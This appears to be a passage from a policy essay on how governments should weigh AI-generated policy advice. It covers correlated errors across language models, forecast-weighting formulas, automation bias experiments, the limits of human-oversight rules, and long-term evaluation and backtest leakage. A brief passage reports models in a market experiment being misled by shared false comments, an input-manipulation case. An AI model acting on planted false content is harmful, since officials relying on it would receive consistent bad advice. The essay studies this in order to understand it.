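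Even when errors are only weakly correlated between pairs of advisers, all the advisers can be wrong together more often than those correlations suggest. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time. All three are wrong on a quarter of questions, and exactly one is wrong on the rest, with each adviser equally likely to be the one. The errors of any two advisers are uncorrelated, but all three are wrong together twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found such a pattern in 67 recent models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while their pairwise correlations implied about 2.1%.

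The form of the question also mattered. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, Chen found 10 that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer, but none that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form. Ministers rarely ask their advisers multiple-choice questions, so the written version is the better guide to policy advice.

Chen also shows that on hard questions, a majority vote among three randomly chosen models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. But a mix of similarly accurate models beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. A ministry that wants several opinions should therefore choose a few models of similar quality, and should not expect a large gain.

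### The case for shared judgement

Agreement between models can be useful when they agree on something true, as in Ross and colleagues' market. Every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction when they all read harmless comments, but when they all read the same false comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. For a government whose departments all use one model, checking the shared documents may do more good than buying a second model that reads the same ones.

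Hedden and Raghavan add that human decision-makers are not independent either, since they share a culture, biases and sources. They also argue that a single shared system can still draw on varied assessments. In their simulations of hiring, a single system that averaged many independent assessments did slightly better than employers who each used their own assessment, and both did better than a system with only one assessment. Because the advantage came from averaging independent assessments, a government that builds such a system from models with highly correlated errors will gain much less.

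Correlated model errors also do little harm if people don't adopt them. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters had adopted them in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models later gave, but once Spiro allowed for the crowd's movement towards the true outcome, the remaining shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them. Officials may well be more likely to copy a model on subjects where its answers are better informed than their own.

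### A few suppliers

Britain's central government gets most of its AI models from a few American companies. According to a disclosure in November 2026, ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools rely on models from US firms. Redbox offered models from three companies, and Spiro's three models came from the same companies, so using both tools added no new supplier.

Dependence on cloud computing is even more widespread. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95% of British central and local public bodies bought services from the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, and that those companies or their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion spent with major technology suppliers. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, says the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with relying on so few providers.

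Relying on a few AI models carries a different risk from relying on a few cloud companies. When a cloud company fails, many agencies lose their tools on the same day and everyone notices, but agencies that use the same model may all receive the same bad advice while everything appears to work. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models states that because copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

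Political decisions abroad can also cut off access to models. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes concern in Britain after the US government ordered a suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June. A British-owned model would protect against such an order, but its advice would not necessarily be independent, because a new developer would probably train it on much of the same text as existing models and with similar methods.

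### What would make a second opinion independent?

One approach is to use different data. Bommasani and colleagues' experiment with credit and census records supports this, though they tested small models, not chatbots. A ministry has no control over a commercial model's training data, but it can choose which documents the model reads. It could give one model the official rent statistics and another the case files of debt advisers, then compare the forecasts. But if both models share a wrong assumption about how landlords behave, the different documents may not correct it.

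Governments could also use different methods, and researchers have tested a limited form of this using only language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) picked the 200 most varied groups of models and compared them with groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A calculation that uses household budgets to work out how many tenants could not afford the new rent differs from a chatbot's forecast much more than two chatbots' forecasts differ from each other. Officials can also inspect the calculation's assumptions.

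The third possibility is to consult local experts before anyone opens the chatbot. Suppose the ministry's analyst is as accurate as the model and her errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the model's. Together they are equivalent to 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 independent advisers, more than any number of models with a correlation of 0.77 could provide. The order matters because an analyst who has already seen the model's forecast of 10,000 households may move her own estimate towards it, and her agreement would then partly reflect the model's forecast rather than her own judgement. The experiments on combining models don't test this order, and the 0.2 is an assumption.

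Local experts can share the models' mistakes even if they never use a model. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's errors across five subject areas already resembled those of the models, which suggests that the models had picked up human biases from their training text. Five subject areas is a very small sample, but separate institutions also made the same mistake about the fiscal multiplier. An analyst is most likely to add something if she knows facts missing from the published research, such as how many local landlords have already stopped accepting tenants on housing benefit.

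## How far should officials defer to AI advice?

If a ministry's analyst and its AI model produce different forecasts of rent arrears, the minister has to decide how much weight to give each forecast and then how strongly to act on the result. In an ideal case, both questions have exact mathematical answers. In practice, officials follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice. The mathematics doesn't cover recommendations that weigh tenants' interests against taxpayers'.

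### The best weight on a model's forecast

Suppose the analyst expects a new rent ceiling to add £45 million to rent arrears, and the model forecasts £60 million. In the past, her forecasts have typically been off by £10 million and the model's by £5 million. If the minister gives the model a weight of w and the analyst the remaining 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is:

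w²σa² + (1 − w)²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

Here σh is the human's typical error, σa is the AI model's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The weight that makes the squared error as small as possible is:

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

If the errors are independent, the weight on the model's forecast, w, is 100/125 = 0.8, and the best forecast is £57 million. If their correlation is 0.5, w is 75/75 = 1. The analyst's forecast then adds nothing, and the minister should use the model's £60 million.

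| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Typical error at that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | £4.5 million | £5.6 million |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | £4.8 million | £6.0 million |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | £5.0 million | £6.6 million |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | £4.8 million | £7.0 million |

Splitting the difference between the model and the analyst is worse in every row than using the model alone, which has a typical error of £5 million. If the errors are independent, any weight on the model between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as the model alone. The analyst's view therefore justifies a small adjustment to the model's estimate, but giving it much more weight increases the error.

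In the last row, the weight on the model exceeds 1, which puts the best forecast at £62.7 million, further from the analyst's figure than the model's forecast is. This happens because the analyst and the model tend to make the same mistakes and hers are larger, so if her forecast is well below the model's, both are probably too low. Ministers should not rely on this in practice, because it works only if they know the correlation precisely. It is safer to conclude that the analyst's forecast stops helping once the correlation reaches the ratio of the model's error size to hers, here 5/10.

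The formula assumes that the minister knows how large the errors usually are. With ten past forecasts, she could estimate a typical error only to within about 22%, and the correlation would remain very uncertain. If she has no idea which forecaster is more accurate, equal weights are the natural choice. The best weight can also vary by case. If the analyst has recent knowledge of one town, her forecast for that town deserves more weight than her average record suggests.

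The formula also assumes that neither forecaster is biased. If the model has an unknown bias of £10 million on top of its usual scatter, its expected squared error rises from 25 to 125, and the best weight to give it falls from 0.8 to 0.44. A known bias would do no harm, because the minister could subtract it.

Finally, the quantity has to be a matter of fact. Arrears will rise by some amount, and one forecast will turn out closer to it, but there is no such figure for how much a government ought to care about arrears.

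*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a version of this formula that leaves out correlation to describe how people combine advice with their own opinion. It weights each source in proportion to 1/σ². Under this version, adding a second model with the same typical error of £5 million would cut the analyst's weight from 20% to 11%. But if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, as in the forecasting study in the previous section, and hers are independent of both, she should keep 18%, deferring only slightly more to two models that agree against her than to one.

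### Acting on an uncertain forecast

A minister can fully accept a forecast and still doubt that she should act on it at full strength. In 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out how strongly a government should act when it is unsure how well its policy will work.

Take a ministry that wants 10,000 fewer households in arrears. Each extra £1 million of housing benefit lifts 1,000 households out of arrears on average, but the true figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 500. Let y be the gap to close, x the amount spent (the "dose"), b̄ the average effect of each unit, and σb the standard deviation of that effect. The expected squared distance from the target is:

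(y − b̄x)² + σb²x²

The first term shrinks as spending approaches the level that would close the gap on average. The second term grows with spending, because a larger dose multiplies any mistake about the effect. The best dose is:

x = b̄y / (b̄² + σb²)

With households in thousands and money in millions of pounds, this gives 10/1.25 = 8. The ministry should spend £8 million, even though it expects to fall 2,000 households short of its target.

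Suppose the adviser has the average effect right but reports a standard deviation of 100 instead of 500. The formula then gives £9.9 million. Using the adviser's numbers, the ministry would expect a squared miss of about 1, but the true expected squared miss is 24.5, compared with 20 at the correct dose. So overconfidence alone leads to too strong a policy, and an auditor who checked only whether the adviser's forecasts were right on average would find no fault. A minister should therefore ask a model for a range as well as a number, although the ranges, which were mostly reliable in Vivalt's tests, may be less reliable for vaguer questions.

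Brainard's result depends on what the ministry is uncertain about. If it knows exactly how well the benefit works but not how many households will need help, that uncertainty doesn't change the best dose. Spending less would add a predictable shortfall without making the number of households any less uncertain. The two kinds of uncertainty can also offset each other. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5,000 households and the benefit tends to work better when the gap is larger, with a correlation of 0.8, the best dose rises from £8 million to £9.6 million.

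Caution is also wrong when doing too little does far more harm than doing too much. Brainard's formula treats a shortfall and an overshoot of the same size as equally bad, which may be reasonable for setting a benefit level but not for providing hospital beds in an epidemic. Some policies fail completely when scaled back. A flood wall built to 80% of the necessary height may protect nobody, and a bank guarantee that covers 80% of deposits may not stop customers from withdrawing their money.

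Officials also have reason to act more strongly when a problem grows if left alone. Unpaid rent can lead to court fees and eviction, and if the ministry doesn't know how quickly this happens, doing too little now is more dangerous. Brainard's argument favours policies whose effects are well known, but the existing policy may be no better understood than the proposed one. If the ministry can start small and reverse the policy easily, it can also learn how well the policy works before adopting it at full scale.

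### What people do with advice

Researchers usually test for automation bias by giving people bad advice and seeing whether they follow it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow algorithmic advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Testing for it requires comparing how people respond to advice that agrees with their beliefs and advice that conflicts with them.

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for both. Participants assessed a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but participants may have trusted both sources too much.

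The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case their alertness could fade as they forget the scandal.

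Dutch police officers did show a different kind of selective adherence. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested how officers responded to recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The experiment varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This habit can lead officers to reject faulty advice, but it also leads them to reject good advice that would have corrected their prejudices. An official who follows advice only when she already agrees with it will make the same decisions she would have made alone, but probably with more confidence.

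Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Each participant saw ten aircraft for a few seconds each and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

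In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. These figures understate the problem because the advice was correct in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the predicted rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets.

However, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice, so some of what Kahn and colleagues count as bias may have been sensible. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI could explain part of the gap, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of military training.

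The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. It is usually sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more, but in this experiment chance decided whether the advice was correct, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. A government that certifies AI tools as tested should expect its better trained officials to rely on the certificate, whether or not it is deserved.

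Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust. If about half the recommendations were correct, participants would have had to reject nearly nine in ten of the correct ones. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

Liu and Sinchaisri ran an experiment that comes closer to the work of a ministry. They asked 69 people on a university course to act as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. Participants made a first forecast, received a number supposedly from an AI system or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

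Participants who saw one source gave a weight of 0.65 to an official municipal AI system and 0.55 each to a personal AI assistant and a human expert. These differences could easily be due to chance, and by another measure the human expert had the most influence. When participants saw both AI sources, they kept a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast. In the first set of tasks, the advice helped them reduce their average error from 69.4 to 45.6. A weight of 0.65 on the advice would have been reasonable, though somewhat below the optimum, if participants had been half as accurate as an independent adviser.

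Participants differed widely in how often they sought advice, which these averages don't show. When they had to type a four-character code to see the personal assistant's number, they obtained it about half the time. With ten characters, this fell to about a quarter, partly because many ran out of time. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three always did. A ministry's average deference could likewise combine officials who accept all the advice with officials who never open the tool.

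Liu and Sinchaisri also examine what an adviser should do if it expects the decision-maker to consult a chatbot. A department that believes arrears will rise by £50 million, and knows that the minister's chatbot will estimate £60 million, could write £40 million in its submission so that she averages the two and arrives at £50 million. In the experiment, the average error was 24.9 with advice adjusted in this way and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if it worked, this would be a bad practice for a government. A minister who didn't open the chatbot would act on £40 million, and ministers could no longer tell from any submission what their departments really thought.

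The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, finds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the design of the tool and how accountable people are for the result. Giving all officials the same correction, such as telling them to trust models less, would therefore improve some officials' decisions and worsen others'.

### Do people and models do better together?

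Most AI tools for officials are built in the hope that a person and a model together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

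| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore helped people a good deal, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

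With the best weights, a combination of a person's and an AI's judgments will do at least as well on average as the better of the two, because it can give that one all the weight. So when a combination does worse, it is because people trust the AI too little or in the wrong cases. As models improve, more tasks will be like the hotel review task, where people's changes made the AI's answers worse.

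Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. This weakens the case that showing a minister a range is enough, though the experiments mostly tested quick choices between fixed options, not decisions about how large a policy should be. About 10% of the results came from creative tasks such as writing. In these, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.19, but this could be chance. Drafting a ministerial submission is a creative task, while the minister who reads it chooses between options, so AI may help the official more than the minister.

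Trials with public officials give mixed results too. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff who used generative AI gave answers 17% higher in quality than a control group's in a document comprehension task, but 12% lower in a data analysis task. In a separate trial published in 2026, adjudicators of legal claims used an AI system to establish facts. They rated it highly, and their work was much better than past records. But a control group working under the same test conditions did just as well without it, so if the agency had compared the results only with its old records, it would have credited the AI with the whole improvement. The AI may only have made different adjudicators' decisions more alike.

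Most trials also ignore how people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose measuring four effects, two of which would show such changes. Few trials are designed to measure these two, so the figures in this example are invented. If first-time users make 80% of decisions correctly and long-time users 75%, the habituation effect is −5 points. If people who lose the tool after long use get 65% right, while people who never had it get 70%, the skilling effect is also −5 points.

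A pilot can also underestimate how much officials will defer to a tool once it is used in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat all cases consistently might ignore a score that is missing from half of them, then start following it when it appears in every file. Raji and Liu's models also allow for people who respond less to a tool after it has raised too many alarms or made visible mistakes. These are hypotheses about behaviour that the researchers tested by simulation, but they give a government reason to repeat its measurements after the pilot ends.

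### Can a person in charge make a bad tool safe?

Many governments respond to these problems by requiring a human to make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

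Green argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them. London police, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms, frequently to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release, and they were harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same score. Training and explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

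His second argument is that such rules do harm even when officials try their best, because they make flawed tools acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing because they could disregard it. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change the decision. Human oversight also shifts the blame for a tool's errors from the managers who bought it to the caseworkers who trusted it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

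Green wrote about decisions on individuals, but his second argument applies well to AI policy advice. A government can announce that ministers make every final decision, and the public may take this as a reason not to ask how accurate the advice is. Redbox's warning footer similarly left responsibility with the user but did not indicate which answers to doubt.

One reply is that some oversight works. Green mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better if they wrote down a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. The bird picture and cadet examples also support this reply, as do Michigan's fraud findings, which were correct somewhat more often when staff were involved. Green could answer that this evidence supports testing oversight in each setting, as he wants, rather than assuming that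 it works.

Another reply is that ministers are better placed than caseworkers to check AI advice. They have days or weeks, and can ask specialists to examine it. But they have less opportunity to learn how good their checks are. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a claim may hear about it from an appeals tribunal, whereas a minister may never learn that a forecast of arrears was wrong.

Green proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. This suits a tool with one purpose, such as scoring fraud risk. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that officials ask about many subjects, from rents to flood defences. A government could instead approve particular uses, such as summarising consultation replies,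 but not others, such as forecasting the effects of a benefit cut.

Institutions can also give false reassurance, as Australia's Ombudsman did about Robodebt. Green's requirement that the evidence be public would make this less likely. Under it, outsiders could have asked to see the legal advice behind Robodebt. The requirement would not help if nobody outside government had the skill or time to read the evidence.

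### Who should decide what matters?

Even if officials could check models perfectly, people would still disagree about who should make the final decision. Supporters of greater deference point out that officials are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. Green criticises government algorithms but cites research in which algorithms made predictions relevant to policy more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If a minister overrules a better forecast on instinct, tenants bear the consequences of her mistake. The analyst whose judgement the model would replace is not elected either.

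People who favour less deference reply that policy is mostly about trade-offs between values, which should be made by someone citizens can question and remove. They also worry that the model may settle a trade-off before a minister sees it. An official who decides what goes into the minister's papers must at least answer for that choice. The Institute for Government notes that officials increasingly use language models to suggest a policy for achieving a goal, as well as to summarise evidence. It also warns that if ministers have their own chatbots, their private offices could find it harder to prioritise the information ministers receive.

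The choice between the two rent ceilings from an earlier section tests both positions. The lower ceiling saves £20 million more than the higher one. The model recommends the lower ceiling and forecasts that it will push 6,000 more households into arrears. The analyst expects only 3,000 more. The minister decides that keeping a household out of arrears is worth £5,000 of public money.

| Forecast of extra households in arrears | Saving per extra household | Ceiling that fits the minister's value of £5,000 |
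|---|---|---|
| The model's 6,000 | £3,333 | Higher |
| The analyst's 3,000 | £6,667 | Lower |
| Both, with a weight of 0.8 on the model: 5,400 | £3,704 | Higher |

The minister has good reason to give the model most of the weight on the number of households and none on what a household's arrears are worth, so telling her to defer more or to defer less would be poor advice. If she defers to the model's forecast, she should reject the ceiling it recommended, but if she ignores the model and trusts her analyst, she ends up with that same ceiling. The model could estimate how tenants, voters or earlier governments value a household's arrears, which is a question of fact, but she would still have to decide whose valuation counts.

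In practice the two parts are harder to separate. Somebody chose to count households in arrears and not children who change schools or tenants who move into overcrowded flats, and to compare two ceilings but leave out building more homes. If a model made those choices, the minister has deferred to it on values before seeing a forecast. Even an accurate forecast can change what people care about. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to the risk of reoffending after seeing a risk score, apparently without noticing. A minister who sees a precise number for arrears and only a vague sentence about overcrowding may likewise give arrears more weight than she otherwise would.

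The value judgement can also distort her reading of the facts. A minister who wants the lower ceiling has a motive to find the analyst's 3,000 more convincing, and she may sincerely believe that she is defending human judgement against a machine. She could guard against this by writing down her £5,000, and the weight she gives each forecaster, before she sees either forecast. Otherwise she can adjust either until the table supports the ceiling she wanted.

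## How can advice be judged when its effects take years to appear?

How much weight a minister should give a model depends on how accurate its past forecasts were. A ministry can check a forecast of next year's rent arrears by waiting a year. But if a model recommends a preschool reform to raise the children's earnings as adults, the ministry can't check that forecast for about twenty years, and by then nobody will still be using the model.

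Even after the results arrive, the advice is still hard to judge. If 84% of the children finish school, compared with 80% of an earlier generation, the reform may have caused the rise, or the rise may have happened anyway. Nobody can observe how the same children would have done without the reform. Even a reliable estimate of the reform's effect doesn't show whether the advice was good. The model may have recommended classes of twelve, the minister may have approved classes of twenty to save money, and the districts may have failed to find qualified teachers. Officials who kept no record of each step can't tell whether the advice, the decision or the execution was at fault.

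### Early results can mislead in both directions

Between 1994 and 1998, Moving to Opportunity, an experiment run by the US housing department, enrolled 4,604 poor families from public housing in five cities. A lottery divided them into three groups. One group received housing vouchers that for the first year were valid only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, another received ordinary vouchers, and the control group received none. Early evaluations found that moving improved adults' mental and physical health but did not raise the earnings of adults or older children.

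*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records up to 2012. Among children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, the offer of a restricted voucher raised average annual income in their mid-twenties by $1,624. Only 48% of the families used the voucher, so the gain per child who moved was about twice as large, at $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average income. The offer also raised college attendance from 16.5% to 19%. For children who were 13 to 18 at the time, the estimated effects were slightly negative, though this could be due to chance. The offer never raised the parents' earnings.

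The gain took so long to appear because the children who benefited were too young to work. When Chetty and colleagues used only the data up to 2008 and did not separate the children by age, they found no economic effect on the children. An evaluator who reported that year, at least ten years after the families enrolled, would have called the vouchers an economic failure. Dividing a sample by age after an experiment can produce patterns by chance, but Chetty and colleagues had chosen their hypothesis about age in advance, based on a study of five million families. The result also survived a test that allowed for the other ways of dividing the sample.

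Tennessee's preschool programme went the other way. It offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and used a lottery to choose among them. Researchers followed 2,990 of the applicants and tested some of them individually. At the end of the year, the children who had attended were about a third of a standard deviation ahead. By the end of kindergarten, most of that lead had disappeared. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, report what the offer of a place did to later scores on the state's tests:

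| Test | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 SD | −0.13 SD |
| Mathematics | −0.12 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Science | −0.10 SD | −0.13 SD |

All of these except third-grade reading are too large to attribute to chance, and the estimated effects of attending, rather than just being offered a place, are nearly twice as large. By sixth grade, 11.7% of the children offered a place were in special education, compared with 8.4% of the others, and 23.1% had broken school rules at some point, compared with 18.5%. The special education figure is ambiguous, because preschool gives staff an extra year to identify children who need help, but it is harder to find such an explanation for the test scores. The programme met nine of the ten quality standards that experts recommended at the time.

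Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that Dale Farran, one of the researchers, blames too much group instruction and rigid control of behaviour. Steven Barnett of Rutgers University suggests the later school years may be at fault, but told Chalkbeat that "no one knows what went wrong in Tennessee". The results may also change after sixth grade. A study in Boston found that children from the city's preschools were more likely to graduate from high school, although a lottery study there had found no difference in third-grade test scores. According to Vanderbilt University, the Tennessee team has continued to follow its children through high school.

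An adviser who recommended Tennessee's programme would have looked right after one year but wrong after eight. Recommending the vouchers for the children's sake would have looked like a mistake for more than a decade.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Early results are more useful if an evaluator knows how they relate to later ones. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome that matters more. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one prediction. They start with older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and estimate the relationship between them. These records don't have to show who took part in any programme. They then measure the early results of a new programme in an experiment, and use this relationship to predict the late outcome for each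 participant and member of the control group. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

In the simplest version, with two early measures, the formula is:

long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2)

Here b₁ and b₂ come from the old records. For example, each extra point of employment in the first year might go with 0.3 points more employment over nine years, and each extra £100 of quarterly earnings with one point more. If a training programme raises first-year employment by 10 points and quarterly earnings by £200, the predicted effect on employment over nine years is 3 + 2 = 5 points.

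The method depends on three assumptions:

- The participants and the control group are comparable, which a lottery ensures.
- The programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Once an evaluator knows a person's first-year employment and earnings, knowing whether she took part must add nothing to the prediction. This is the surrogacy assumption.
- The early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the old records and in the new programme. This is the comparability assumption.

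Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They set aside the long-term results for 5,445 people in Riverside, where a lottery had decided who could join, and estimated the relationship from 13,725 people in three other places. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average gain so far will continue. The programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

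| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the early gains faded. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the long-term effect. A ministry would have to choose the number of quarters in advance, and if it chose three, its estimate would be a third too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several trials.

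The comparability assumption failed the paper's own test. Employment over the nine years was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same record in the first six quarters. The index probably still came close because a shortfall that affects participants and the control group equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The surrogacy assumption seemed to hold from about the fifth quarter. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, because without it the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4.

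Heart medicine provides a notorious example of a surrogate measure failing. After a heart attack, frequent irregular beats are a sign that a patient may die suddenly. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats without evidence that the drugs prevented sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, gave some of them one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave others a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

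An index built from old patient records would probably have predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths, because patients with fewer irregular beats tended to live longer. More records would only have made the wrong prediction more precise. The drugs must have harmed patients in some way that the count of irregular beats did not capture, and only a trial that counted deaths could reveal the harm. Doctors may then have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they often applied the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

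The Tennessee case looks like a similar failure. Five-year-olds with higher test scores generally do better at school later, so an index based on scores at the end of preschool would very likely have predicted a lasting gain. AI advice could make such failures more common. A model that compares hundreds of possible reforms and recommends the one with the highest index may well pick a reform, such as intensive test practice, that raises early scores without helping the children later.

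### Testing an adviser on the past

A backtest avoids the wait by using past decisions whose long-term results are already known. The tester gives a model the documents that officials had at the time, asks for a forecast or recommendation, and compares the answer with what happened. In principle, a ministry could test a model on fifty reforms from the 1990s in an afternoon.

Past policies are a flawed test because the model's training data probably includes their results. A current model is likely to have been trained on Chetty and colleagues' paper on Moving to Opportunity, or on one of the many articles about it. Researchers call this leakage or lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling after a loan to make drug ingredients. A model that seems to forecast the market's reaction to the loan may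 be recalling it from training data.

Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work well. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models being unable to tell reliably which of their knowledge predates that date. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier studies in finance that found lookahead bias even when the prompt warned against it.

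Leakage can have a large effect on scores. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the 568 questions in the study of correlated errors as probably leaked, because all three models had given the correct answer with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions, the models' Brier scores were 32–36% worse. Part of this change comes from removing easy questions, since the human crowd, which had forecast before the events, also scored 19% worse on the remaining questions.

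*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two explanations more carefully. It compares a model's performance on questions resolved before and after the end of its training data, using the crowd's forecasts at the time to adjust for difficulty. If the crowd found both sets equally hard but the model did much better on the older ones, leakage probably explains the difference.

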